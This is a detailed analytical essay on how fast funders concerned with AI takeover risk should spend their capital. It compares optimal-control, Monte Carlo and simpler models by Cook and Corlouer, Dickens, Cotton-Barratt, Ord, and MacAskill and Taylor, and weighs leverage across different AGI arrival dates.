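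Those three companies aren't typical. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that in the first half of 2026 OpenAI's lobbying spending nearly doubled to $2.2 million and Anthropic's nearly tripled to $3.5 million. Google and Microsoft spent around $6.5 million and $5 million, about as much as in previous years. The four companies' combined spending rose by roughly a quarter.

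The companies may be spending more because they are buying more influence, not because its price has risen. But where lobbyists compete for the same officials' attention, what a budget buys may depend on its size relative to everyone else's. If so, and if η is 0.2, growth of 25% in the others' spending corresponds to a κ of about 4%, and growth of 61% to a κ of about 10%. Cook and Corlouer's 8% lies between the two, but the agreement is rough at best because some of this spending comes from companies that want stricter rules and would help a safety funder.

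Influence can also become cheaper. In an exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI funds' direct spending went to contested general election races, and campaign finance observers told him that the industry had noticed how unpopular AI had become. OpenAI's president also dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after employees objected. For a funder who wants stricter regulation, public sympathy may outweigh opponents' spending.

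Winning an election doesn't guarantee lasting influence either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's donors oppose. Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, ten of whom won, including Scott Wiener, the author of California's AI law. Wiener already held the views Public First wanted to promote, so its influence through him is less likely to fade while he is in office. But members of the House of Representatives serve two-year terms, so a funder may have to help pay for the next campaign too.

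## What the full numerical models recommend

A model that combines fading influence, an S-shaped success curve and a realistic timeline has no simple formula for the best spending rate, so the base case and its variants each leave something out. A computer can still search for the best schedule. Cook and Corlouer built the most detailed model of this kind and released it as a notebook where funders can enter their own guesses for about 40 inputs.

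### How the Cook and Corlouer model works

The model follows the funder's money, research and influence from 2022 onwards:

dM/dt = r(t) × M − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^η_R × R^α_R − λ_R × R

dI/dt = c(t) × x_I^η_I × I^α_I − λ_I × I

The return, r(t), starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The factor c(t) shrinks as competition makes influence more expensive. Cook and Corlouer used Open Philanthropy's grants to estimate how much research and influence existed in 2022, guessing that these grants made up two thirds of all spending. That gives past spending of $198 million on research and $167 million on influence.

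Research and influence combine into preparedness, S, which sets the chance of success, Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))). The funder chooses the spending schedule that makes the following as large as possible:

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt, from t = 0 to ∞

For each possible arrival date, this calculation multiplies the chance of success on that date by the probability that AGI arrives then, discounts the result, and adds it to the total.

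The method for finding the best schedule is called optimal control. It gives each stock a shadow price, v, which is the amount by which one extra unit of the stock at time t would raise U. A good schedule has to satisfy three conditions. At every moment, the last dollar spent on research must be worth as much as the last dollar spent on influence and as a dollar saved. For research, this means

v_M = v_R × η_R × x_R^(η_R − 1) × R^α_R

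Each shadow price must also change at the right speed over time. If H is the sum of Q × p × e^(−dt) and of each stock's growth multiplied by its shadow price, the rule is

dv_M/dt = −∂H/∂M, and likewise for R and I

For money, the rule gives dv_M/dt = −r × v_M. The shadow price of a dollar falls at the rate of return, because a dollar held today grows into more than one dollar later. For research, when α_R is zero, the shadow price equals all the good that a unit can still do across later arrival dates, after fading. In the base case, the same principle meant that a dollar had to do equal good at every date. The last condition is that, at the end of the period, the funder has no money left and extra research or influence is worth nothing.

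The formulas above correct three misprints on Cook and Corlouer's web page. The page leaves out the reciprocal in the success function, so Q would always be above 1 and would fall as preparedness rose. It omits the minus sign from the rule for shadow prices. It also subtracts an already negative depreciation rate for influence, which would make influence grow by itself.

The model specifies how much money, research and influence the funder starts with, but not the starting shadow prices. The computer therefore starts with a trial schedule for the whole period up to 2100 and adjusts it until it fits the equations, the starting stocks and the conditions at the end.

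### Nine recommendations

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three timelines and three levels of difficulty, with no warning period before AGI arrives. The difficulty depends on the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 and on the steepness of the success curve, l, which is 0.20 in the easy case, 0.10 in the medium case and 0.05 in the hard one. The last four columns below follow from these inputs:

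| Difficulty | Chance of success in 2022 | Units of preparedness needed for an even chance | Gain from first 10 units | Gain from second 10 | Gain from third 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 5.5 | 46 points | 24 points | 4 points |
| Medium | 10% | 22 | 13 points | 22 points | 24 points |
| Hard | 4% | 64 | 2 points | 4 points | 6 points |

The next table gives the recommended spending rates, averaged over 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show how much better the best schedule does than spending 2% of capital on research and 2% on influence every year. For comparison, the bottom row applies the base-case formula with an 8.5% return, a 2% discount rate and an η of 0.3.

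| Difficulty | Median of 2030 | Median of 2040 | Median of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+37.6%) | 18% (+18.4%) | 15% (+11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39.3%) | 12% (+14.9%) | 10% (+12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12.3%) | 6–8% (+5.85%) | 5–9% (+1.55%) |
| Base case | 12% | 5% | 3% |

The gains are relative, so if spending 4% a year gave a 20% chance of success, a gain of 39.3% would raise that chance to about 28%.

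All nine rates are above the base case and above the 3% or less that funders were spending at the time. Rising prices are probably one reason, since the full model spends about half the money on influence, which the base case doesn't include. The timelines are probably another, because Cook and Corlouer fitted a curve with an early peak and a long tail to each forecast. The curve with a median of 2040 peaks in about 2027, so much of the benefit of preparing comes early even though the median is 18 years after the 2022 starting point.

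In this model, a funder can spend at a high rate without running down its capital. If the return falls at the assumed speed, it averages about 14% a year between 2022 and 2030, so a fund that spends 12% a year, as in the medium case with a 2040 median, would still grow. At a 7% return, the same spending rate would shrink the fund by about 5% a year.

A harder problem raises the optimal spending rate if the median date for AGI is 2030, but lowers it if the median is 2040 or 2050. This is probably because, in the hard case, each additional 10 units of preparedness adds more to the chance of success than the last, so small efforts do little and large ones are needed. A funder with decades to spare can grow its money before making a large effort, but one that expects AGI within eight years doesn't have time for that and does best to build as much preparedness as it can before AGI arrives.

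In the easy case, the first few units provide most of the benefit. A funder should buy them at once, even with long timelines, because there is always some chance that transformative AI will arrive early. A funder with short timelines can slow down after buying them, because the third 10 units add less than a tenth as much as the first 10.

Judging by the gains in brackets, a funder would lose little by choosing the wrong rate in the hard case with a 2050 median, where the best schedule found is only 1.55% better than spending 4% a year. The loss would be much larger with a 2030 median and medium difficulty. Cook and Corlouer regard these gains as lower bounds, because better schedules may exist and because they valued the 4% plan over an unlimited period but the best schedule only up to 2100.

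### When capital grows more slowly

The assumption that capital would grow by 20% a year was the first to fail, because it depended on Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. Cook and Corlouer tested two more pessimistic cases, one in which growth starts at 10% and falls to 5% within about five years, and one in which it stays at 5%. In both cases, the recommended spending rate was lower than with the standard inputs, but still higher than both what funders were spending and the growth rate of the capital.

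According to Cook and Corlouer's model, even a funder whose money grows at an ordinary rate should let their capital shrink. In the base case, capital should shrink only when h + d is greater than the return. With a 5% return and a 2% discount rate, that means a median arrival date less than about 23 years away. The two results are therefore similar for the forecasts that most funders now take seriously.

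### A rate that works in many possible worlds

The nine cases assume that the funder knows how hard the problem is and how quickly returns diminish. In November 2022, Cook and Corlouer added a Monte Carlo simulation that drops this assumption. It repeatedly draws nearly all the inputs at random from probability distributions and searches for spending schedules that do well on average.

The recommended rates are much lower. If the funder must spend the same share of capital every year, divided equally between research and influence, the best share is 4–6%. If the rate may change once, in 2030, the best plan is to spend about 8% a year until then and about 6% afterwards.

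Part of the difference comes from requiring a constant spending rate. At a return of 8.5%, a funder who spends 30% a year has only about 12% of the original capital left after ten years, and little more than 1% after twenty. That is fine if AGI arrives early, but leaves almost nothing to spend if it arrives late. A good schedule in the main model starts high and then falls, and letting the rate change even once moves the simulation's result toward that pattern.

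Uncertainty lowers the spending rate further, as it did for the funder who was unsure whether the hazard was 30% or 3%. Capital can also fall in some years of the simulation, and slower capital growth lowers the best spending rate in this model.

The simulation also includes a warning period, in which the funder learns that AGI is close and can still spend some of their savings, which makes saving less risky. The nine cases don't include a warning period, and Cook and Corlouer expected that removing it from the simulation would raise the recommended spending rates.

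The 4% plan used as the benchmark for the nine cases is within the best range for a constant rate, so the gains of up to 39% are poor evidence that a funder should choose a higher constant rate. The gains probably come from fitting the schedule to a timeline and a level of difficulty that no funder knows. But the simulation used few samples, and the description of a version with four separate periods includes a warning not to take its results too seriously.

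### Building capacity and using it up

Cook and Corlouer also built a second model, which divides the funder's resources differently. Capacity, K, includes money but also skilled people, trust and general understanding of the problem, all of which can grow. The funder can use capacity to produce direct work, C, which helps immediately but perishes quickly. Examples are adding safety measures to current AI systems and asking a policymaker for a favour. The equations are

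dK/dt = r(t) × K − x

dC/dt = c(t) × x^η − λ_C × C

Here x is the capacity that the funder uses up each year. Capacity grows by 40% a year at first and eventually by 20%. Direct work has a λ_C of 0.5, so about 61% of it is still useful after one year and 37% after two. The chance of success again follows an S-shaped curve, but it depends only on direct work. In the medium case, using half of all capacity for one year would give a 25% chance of success if AGI arrived that year.

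With a median of 2040 or 2050, the model recommends using up to about 3% of capacity a year. With a median of 2030, it recommends 5–10%. Cook and Corlouer say this supports their conclusion that funders should spend more, but the percentages don't measure the same thing as those in the main model. Training a new researcher costs money but adds to capacity, so a funder could spend a great deal while using little capacity. They consider the main model a clearer guide to action.

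Oddly, the schedule's heaviest use of capacity begins after the most likely date for AGI to arrive. One reader found this so counterintuitive that they asked whether it was a reason to reject the model. Cook and Corlouer explain that waiting remains worthwhile as long as capacity grows faster than the discounted probability of arrival falls.

The explanation makes sense, but it shows how much depends on the growth assumption. If success were roughly proportional to direct work, the funder would always gain by waiting longer. Capacity grows by at least 20% a year, which outweighs both the 2% discount rate and the fall in the probability density of arrival, which is never more than about 14% a year on the curves that fit the model's three timelines. The funder stops waiting only because the success curve flattens or the period ends. A movement that could grow by 20% a year indefinitely might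 be right to wait, but AI safety funding lost its largest fortune when FTX collapsed.

### Why Dickens's model recommends less

In 2021 Michael Dickens used a much simpler model to test whether funders should spend faster if they expect AGI sooner. It has six inputs: the starting capital, the return on investment, the median amount of research needed to make AGI safe, the uncertainty about that amount, the median arrival date, and the uncertainty about that date.

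The funder decides how much to spend on research once a decade for two centuries. If total research has reached the required amount when AGI arrives, humanity survives and the funder can spend the remaining money on whatever is valuable by then; otherwise, everyone dies. The funder's welfare is the logarithm of the remaining capital if humanity survives and zero if it doesn't.

| Median arrival | Recommended spending |
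|---|---|
| 10 years away | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 2050 | Rises to a peak of 3% a year within a few decades of the median |
| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Dickens concluded that shorter timelines call for faster spending, but noted that the recommended rate never went above 5% a year, even when AGI was probably about ten years away. Cook and Corlouer recommended spending 25–35% a year for a median AGI timeline of eight years.

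The largest reason for the gap is probably that Dickens's model values leftover money. Money unspent when AGI arrives is still useful if things go well, so every dollar of research has an opportunity cost that Cook and Corlouer leave out. An earlier draft of the model gave leftover money no value, and it recommended spending a much larger share each decade, and in some conditions the entire budget at once. Dickens changed it because he thought that if money had no other use, the model would trivially recommend spending a lot on AI safety. A reader preferred the draft because it seemed strange to reserve money for AI safety before AGI but allow it for any purpose afterwards.

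Two other differences make Dickens's model more favourable to waiting. Dickens assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so a funder who has waited can catch up in a single decade. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a sudden burst of spending achieves little because returns diminish steeply within each year. Dickens's model also has no separate stock of influence that becomes more expensive each year.

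The 5% ceiling may also depend on an arbitrary choice of units for money. This happens if welfare is exactly the logarithm of leftover capital and extinction counts as zero. Suppose a funder with $4 billion is deciding whether to spend half. If money is measured in millions, having $4 billion left has a value of ln 4,000, or 8.3, and having $2 billion left has a value of 7.6. Spending half is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by at least 9% of its current level. If money is measured in billions, the values are 1.4 and 0.7, and the chance of survival has to double. A funder who uses this kind of model therefore has to decide explicitly how much survival is worth compared with a larger fortune.

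Dickens also applied his model to people's time instead of money. He assumed that recruiting and training earned a 20% return, that the field had 1% of the labour it needed, and that the median arrival date for transformative AI was 2050. The optimal plan in the model was then to do nothing but recruit and train until 2050. A 20% growth rate therefore leads to very late action in both this model and Cook and Corlouer's second model, although they differ in almost every other way.

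### How reliable the numbers are

All of these recommendations depend on guesses, and Cook and Corlouer's model requires the most. Most of those guesses came from a few minutes' thought. Because the intervals around them are wide, a spending rate of, say, 12% is an example of the model's output rather than an estimate of what a funder should spend.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. For the hard case with a 2050 median, the average rate is about 5%, 6.5% or 9% in different sentences. With a 2040 median, it is 6% in one place and 8% in another. In one passage, the best schedule for medium difficulty and a 2040 median is around 30% better than spending 4% a year, about twice the 14.9% in the table. The steepness for the medium case is 0.10 in a footnote but 0.15 in the list of inputs. The higher value would reduce the preparedness needed for an even chance from 22 units to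 15.

The timeline curve starts at zero and rises gradually. With a 2030 median, it gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving within two years of 2022, compared with 16% under a constant hazard with the same median. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge this problem for their second model, where allowing for AGI in the next few years would raise the initial spending rate.

The problem is less serious for a funder who is very uncertain. A curve of the same type fitted to the Metaculus forecast of October 2026 for a general AI system gives a 15% to 19% chance of arrival in the first year, depending on which two points of the forecast the funder enters. That choice also mattered in 2022, when the Metaculus quartiles were 2030, 2040 and 2072. Entering the first two gives an 11% chance of arrival within four years, and the last two give 16%.

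The computer also doesn't always find the best schedule. The conditions on shadow prices are necessary for an optimum but not sufficient. With an S-shaped success curve, a plan to hurry and a plan to save may both satisfy them, and the software may stop at the worse one. Cook and Corlouer used additional methods to avoid this but say these methods don't always succeed.

The results for the hard case with a 2030 median show why this is a concern. The best schedule, which spends about 35% a year, is 15% better than spending exactly the return each year but only 12.3% better than spending 4% a year. These figures imply that spending 4% does slightly better than spending the whole return, which starts at 20%, even though the best rate is higher than both. That could be right if spending 4% works as a bet on transformative AI arriving late, but the two comparisons may come from different runs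 or periods.

A reader made the more basic objection that funders would have to lower their standards a great deal to spend at the recommended rates, and that the worst projects might do harm, for instance by giving the movement a reputation for wasting money. In the model, additional spending always does some good, however much the funder has already spent that year. The reader also suggested that funders might already be supporting every project that seemed worthwhile, in which case a higher target would achieve nothing until somebody created more projects.

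Philip Trammell, the model's most expert critic, thought it was largely on the right track for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget and whose decisions don't affect what others do. But he found mistakes that he thought were large enough to make its numerical conclusions unreliable. He had read it quickly and barely looked at some sections. He advised anyone who wanted to calculate a spending schedule to start from this model and check it very carefully.

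One of the mistakes concerns the warning period. Trammell noticed that the value of spending during it, compared with spending before it, depends on the units of money. Cook and Corlouer wanted research spending to be less effective during the warning period, so they lowered its returns exponent from 0.3 to 0.05. The table shows what this does to $100 million of spending in a year:

| Unit of money | Research before the warning (exponent 0.3) | Research after it (exponent 0.05) | After, as a share of before |
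|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 251 | 2.5 | 1% |
| Millions of dollars | 4.0 | 1.3 | 32% |
| Billions of dollars | 0.5 | 0.9 | 178% |

If the model counts money in billions, the change that was supposed to make late spending less effective makes it more effective.

Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after a warning, so the error doesn't affect them. He added that the model measures money in millions and the funder has thousands of millions, so lowering the exponent does at least reduce what the money buys. He proposed keeping the same exponent throughout and multiplying the result by a constant, which would remove the dependence on units.

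The reply holds for the nine cases, and probably for the Monte Carlo simulation, which uses the same returns before and after the warning. It doesn't hold for the runs that used the lower exponents to test what a warning period is worth. Even if the units are millions, the reduction to 32% comes from that choice of units, not from anyone's estimate. In a later comment, Cook agreed that this part of the model was "subtly problematic" and said that he had not computed results with a corrected approach.

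Units also affect the main model, because the steepness of the success curve is a guess about how much one unit of research and influence matters. If the model counted money in dollars instead of millions of dollars, the research stock would be about 63 times as large, and the same steepness would make success far easier. This is harmless only if the person choosing the steepness takes the unit into account.

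### What has changed since 2022

None of the nine cases matches the forecasts of 2026. The case with the shortest timelines had a median AGI arrival eight years away and a 25% chance of arrival within five years, and its recommended spending rates were 25–35%. Eli Lifland's median of about mid-2033, nearly seven years away, is closest to this case. The Metaculus median for a general AI system is now about four years away, with a 25% chance by March 2028. With a median that early, the recommended rate would presumably be at least as high, but slower growth of capital would lower it.

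The figures for spending are also out of date. Coefficient Giving alone expected to direct about $1 billion to AI work in 2026, which is 25% of the capital that Cook and Corlouer assumed for 2022. The available capital has changed since then, so the true rate may be quite different, but it is no longer true that funders spend 3% or less. The 10% chance of success in the medium case also needs a new estimate, because it was a guess about the research and influence that existed in 2022.

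Cook hoped to publish a follow-up with shorter timelines, less funding and Trammell's corrections. As of October 2026, no such rerun appears to exist.

The closest thing to a successor is a much simpler rule. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, asks how quickly to give away his own donor-advised fund, an account that holds money set aside for charity. He assumes that money is useless after the "singularity", his term for when AI transforms everything. If he knew the date, he would give the same amount every year until then, because the effects of early gifts can compound, while later gifts benefit from better information.

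Under this rule, a donor who doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive divides the money among the possible dates. If arrival in five years and arrival in ten are equally likely, the donor spends half the fund evenly over five years and the other half evenly over ten. That means giving 15% of the original sum a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five. If the median arrival time is seven years, with a spread of possible dates, the donor gives about 20% of the original sum in the first year and less each year after that.

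If Dickens were certain that AI would arrive in seven years, he would give only 14% a year under his rule. Uncertainty raises the first year's giving here, whereas it lowered the spending rate for the funder who was unsure which of two hazards applied. The effects differ mainly because his rule ignores investment returns, so money saved for a late arrival doesn't grow. He recommends recalculating before each donation, because another year without the singularity changes the forecast.

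His rule is also far from the 5% ceiling of his 2021 model. That model gave value to leftover money, while the new rule gives it none and uses a shorter median. The new rule assumes equal yearly gifts instead of deriving them from a trade-off, so it can't show whether 20% is the best rate. With a seven-year median, a 5% return, a 1% discount rate and an η of 0.3, the base-case formula gives about 13%.

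A commenter argued that leaving out investment returns was a serious omission, because specialised AI funds had done so well that future returns of 50–100% a year seemed reasonable. Dickens answered that he usually assumes 5% after inflation, and that including this would barely change his results. He pointed out that shares that do unusually well for three to five years have tended to underperform the market afterwards, and that investors who know about a trend will already have raised the price.

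This disagreement could determine whether the funder should spend anything now. With a seven-year median, the base-case spending rate falls to zero once the return reaches about 36% a year. On the commenter's figures, the funder should wait while returns stay that high, but on Dickens's figures they should already be giving away a substantial part of the fund every year.

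## Whether work matters more if AI arrives soon or late

A funder must decide how fast to spend and which arrival dates to prepare for. Leverage is how much a given effort improves the outcome if transformative AI arrives on a particular date. A team that installs known safety methods at today's leading companies is most useful if transformative AI arrives within a few years. A programme that introduces school pupils to AI safety would do almost nothing by then, but could matter a great deal by 2045.

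Comparing grants requires multiplying each one's leverage by the probability that AI arrives in the period when the grant would help. The table below uses invented numbers to compare three grants of equal size, each of which helps only if AI arrives in one particular period.

| Arrival | Probability | Leverage (gain in the chance of success) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 20% | 2.0 points | 0.40 points |
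| 2030 to 2039 | 35% | 1.4 points | 0.49 points |
| 2040 or later | 45% | 0.8 points | 0.36 points |

The best grant prepares for transformative AI to arrive in the 2030s, even though arrival after 2040 is more likely and a grant would have more leverage if AI arrived before 2030.

Many grants help for more than one AI arrival date, and their expected gains from each date add up. A grant that adds 0.5 points if AI arrives before 2030, 1.0 if it arrives in the 2030s and 0.6 if it arrives later has an expected gain of 0.72 points. That is more than the expected gain of any of the three grants in the table, although for each arrival date one of those three would add more.

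Leverage also falls as more money goes into preparing for the same date. If the gain from each kind of preparation is proportional to spending raised to the power of 0.3, the best split is 31% on preparing for arrival before 2030, 42% on the 2030s and 27% on later dates. Diminishing returns are therefore a reason to favour the date with the most leverage rather than spend everything on it.

### The argument for preparing for early arrival

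If transformative AI arrives in 2028, nearly all the preparation will have come from people already working on the problem. If it arrives in 2045, people now at school will have contributed too, and governments may have spent heavily. When returns diminish, the same effort therefore adds more if AI arrives soon, because less other work will have been done. The risk of AI takeover is probably also higher in that case, so there is more risk to reduce.

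Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, expressed the argument as a formula. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. Each doubling of the total work then adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it, so the value of one more unit of work is proportional to 1/W, where W is all the work the problem will receive before AI arrives. He compared arrival "soon", within 20 years of 2015, with arrival "later", in the 50 years after that:

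value of work for soon / value of work for later = (p_soon/p_later) × (n_soon/n_later) × (W_later/W_soon)

Here p is the probability of arrival in each period, and n measures how relevant today's work will be. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. He also asked how much work people had already done on each problem, for use in a second model.

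| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work before arrival, later to soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done, later to soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

With the median estimates, work aimed at early arrival was worth about three times as much as work aimed at later arrival (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3), even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

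The formula assumes that work done today doesn't attract any further work. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, it does. The total grows exponentially, and raising it by 1% today leaves it 1% higher at every later date. Since a 1% increase adds the same chance of success whether the total is large or small, early arrival loses its advantage. The value of a unit of work depends instead on how much people have done so far, because one unit is a larger percentage of a smaller total. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work for later arrival is worth one and a half times as much as work for early arrival.

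Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in opposite directions and concluded that the two kinds of work had similar value, with a weak case for doing more to prepare for early arrival. The estimates can't support a firmer conclusion, because his first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every ratio and 153 with the highest.

The probabilities have changed most since then. Metaculus now forecasts that general AI is more than twice as likely to arrive by 2035 as in the following 50 years. With that ratio and the other 2015 medians, even the second model favours early arrival. The expert panel's forecast implies a ratio below one half, which could favour either early or late arrival. The other medians are out of date too, since much of the work since 2015 may have been aimed at early arrival.

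Cotton-Barratt also thought that people would avoid preparing for early arrival because they hate to look silly. Someone who spends 20 years on a danger that has a 1% chance of happening will almost certainly seem, in retrospect, to have wasted them. This bias may since have reversed among people who already work on AI risk. In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord recommends that governments and universities do more to prepare for early arrival, but he thinks that people already in the field are giving it extra weight and may even be betting on it.

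### The value of the future after each arrival date

Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, adds this factor to the comparison between short and long timelines. It defines its three scenarios by when AI can do all the research and development needed to improve AI.

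- By the end of 2027: A leading American company almost certainly gets there first, and progress then speeds up abruptly. Governments have made little use of AI, and no binding international agreement exists. People concerned about safety are rich from their stakes in AI companies but don't have time to spend most of the money well.
- By the end of 2035: The United States probably still leads, but China might, and other companies may have replaced today's leaders. Society has had a decade to get used to AI at roughly its current level or above.
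- By the end of 2045: China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is slower, so human-level AI may be able to do a lot of safety work before anything more capable exists.

If A is the chance of avoiding takeover and V is the value of the future if humanity avoids it, the expected value is A × V. A funder can raise either one, and the gain is the increase multiplied by the other. Work to raise V includes preventing a small group from using AI to seize power.

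MacAskill and Taylor separately estimated V for each scenario as the product of four probabilities. On their scale, 0 is the future after an AI takeover and 1 is the best future humanity could achieve.

| Probability of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No seizure of nearly all power by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
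| No other catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people in power with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure to reflect on those values or to bargain over them | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

The note gives Taylor's last product as 0.14, but the four probabilities multiply to 0.16. With the corrected figure, the future is worth 60–75% more if transformative AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2045, rather than up to 93% more. The future is worth 30–55% more with arrival in 2035 than with arrival in 2027.

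Early arrival scores lower mainly because a sudden jump in AI capability makes a coup easier. If the United States dominates, Taylor puts the chance of a coup at about 22% for arrival in 2027, 10% for 2035 and 7% for 2045. Late arrival scores lower mainly because China is more likely to dominate. Taylor puts the chance of that at 10% for arrival in 2027 and 50% for 2045, and thinks a very small group would end up holding power in about half of those cases.

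MacAskill's products are about a quarter of Taylor's, mostly because he is much more pessimistic about values. This difference has little effect on which date to choose, because that depends only on how each person's estimates compare across scenarios.

A funder can use these ratios to set a threshold. If the funder thinks arrival around 2035 is as likely as arrival around 2027, a grant that prepares for 2027 is better only if it reduces takeover risk by at least 30–55% more than the same money could in 2035. If the funder gives 2035 a 25% chance and 2027 only 15%, the grant for 2027 has to reduce the risk by 2.2 to 2.6 times as much.

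Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policy workers who can start at once may well meet the threshold for 2027, but that funders probably don't, because training people and starting organisations takes years, which makes it hard to spend a large sum effectively before then. It therefore suggests that funders who want to prevent takeover prepare for dates closer to 2035. For work that improves the future in other ways, it tentatively favours dates around 2045, because A is higher when society has had longer to prepare. This advice is weakest for work that depends on influence, since people concerned about safety now have close ties to the leading AI companies and would probably have less access to a government project or a Chinese developer.

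A funder's resources also grow while the funder waits, but this helps only if those resources grow as fast as everyone else's. Cook and Corlouer guess that research spending on AI safety had been growing by 25% a year. If total work continued to grow at that rate, it would be six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and under Cotton-Barratt's assumption a dollar would do a sixth as much good. Money invested at 7% would grow only 1.7-fold over those eight years. Early arrival would still have about three and a half times the leverage, which would more than outweigh a 55% difference in the value of the future.

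If the funder's money also grew by 24% a year, early arrival would have almost no advantage. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the forum version of the note, gives that rate for money committed to effective altruism from 2015 to 2021, excluding FTX. But a funder shouldn't count on 24%. The comparable rate up to mid-2022 was only 6 or 7%, because estimates of the remaining money had roughly halved by then.

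MacAskill and Taylor put little trust in their numbers. They first thought the future would be most valuable if AI arrived late, and wrote that they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had done the exercise on another day. Their method is the more lasting contribution, because it requires funders to consider how much preventing a takeover is worth as well as how many takeovers their money prevents.

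### When to bet on one date

Cook and Corlouer looked for cases in which the funder should bet on a date that their own forecast makes unlikely. Saving for a late arrival when AI will probably come soon is only occasionally the best plan in their model. It requires three conditions:

- The chance of success is very low now, but rises steeply after an amount of preparation that the funder can reach within a few decades.
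- The discount rate is low.
- Influence either doesn't become much more expensive or isn't very important.

Their example assumes a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2030 and a current chance of success of 0.1%. With the steepness they chose for the S-shaped success curve, 20 units of preparedness would raise the chance of success only to 0.7%, while 80 units would raise it to 75%. If a funder can build 20 units before an early arrival, or 80 by saving until after 2042, saving produces a gain more than 100 times as large, provided AI arrives after 2042. A curve fitted to their forecast gives that about a 9% chance, so saving will probably achieve nothing, but it is still worth roughly ten times as much in expectation.

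That late gain also depends on the other two conditions. The discount rate must be low, because over 30 years success keeps 86% of its value at a rate of 0.5% but only 22% at 5%. The funder must also still be able to buy whatever preparedness requires. Saved money can buy research decades later, but it may not buy influence if the price has risen too far. This matters little if research is a good substitute for influence, as it was in their example.

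The opposite bet, on an early arrival when AI is probably far off, makes sense if research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence either fades quickly or soon becomes expensive. The funder can then do little to prepare for a late arrival, because influence bought now will have faded and they won't be able to afford more. With price growth of 8% a year, a 7% return and a returns exponent of 0.2, a budget saved for 20 years buys only about a quarter as much influence as it would today. If research can't make up for the shortfall, the funder may do better to spend heavily on early dates, which are less likely but which they can still prepare for.

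Rising prices are the more dependable of the two reasons for an early bet, as the earlier calculations showed. A very high discount rate also favours an early bet, because late success then counts for little.

Someone undecided should investigate the early bet first. A funder who saves this year can still decide to spend next year, but the chance to prepare for an arrival in 2028 will not return. For this reason, Cook and Corlouer call for more work on the early bet.

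### Which kinds of work should come first

Leverage also depends on when the work is done. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) gives one reason to wait and four to start early.

The reason to postpone research on specific technical problems is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see which work will help. A researcher might spend ten years on a method for making AI safe and then learn that AI developers would have found it anyway, or that the dangerous systems work differently from what the method assumed.

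Ord's reasons to begin early apply mostly to other kinds of work. Course setting means finding out whether the effort is going in the right direction, and a correction is worth more the sooner it comes. Self-improvement means training, better organisation and other lasting gains in ability, which people can use for longer if they make them sooner. Growth means using resources to gain more resources. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though growing too fast might change the movement's values or make it collapse.

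A funder can increase the field's future resources by saving and investing the money or by spending it on recruitment. Recruitment is better if it increases those resources faster than investing would, and if the recruits become useful before AI arrives.

Ord's remaining reason to start early is serial depth, which means that some research has stages that each have to wait for the one before. He was least sure of this reason because his examples from business involved delays of a couple of years at most, but the longest stages in Soares's toy model of alignment take 25 years.

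When Ord wrote, a survey of experts had put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040. He recommended spending the next decade mainly on setting direction and building up people and money, with more research on specific risks in later decades. He allowed for some early research, to learn whether a risk was real and to give the field academic credibility. One reader added that people join a field because someone is already doing interesting research in it, so a movement that only plans may not attract researchers.

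The advice is harder to apply when transformative AI may be only a few years away. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives it a 20% chance of arriving within five years and puts his median at 2038. A project that takes five years to produce results, such as writing a book or founding a research field, then has an 80% chance of producing them in time, so it needs to do only 25% more good than a project with immediate results. Daniel Kokotajlo's median is less than five years away, so for him the slow project would have to do more than twice as much good.

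Slow projects can exceed either threshold. Ord's example is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and he estimates that they have had thousands of times as much impact as he would have had alone. But he chose a project that succeeded, and most new organisations don't grow like that.

### Is work close to arrival worth ten times as much?

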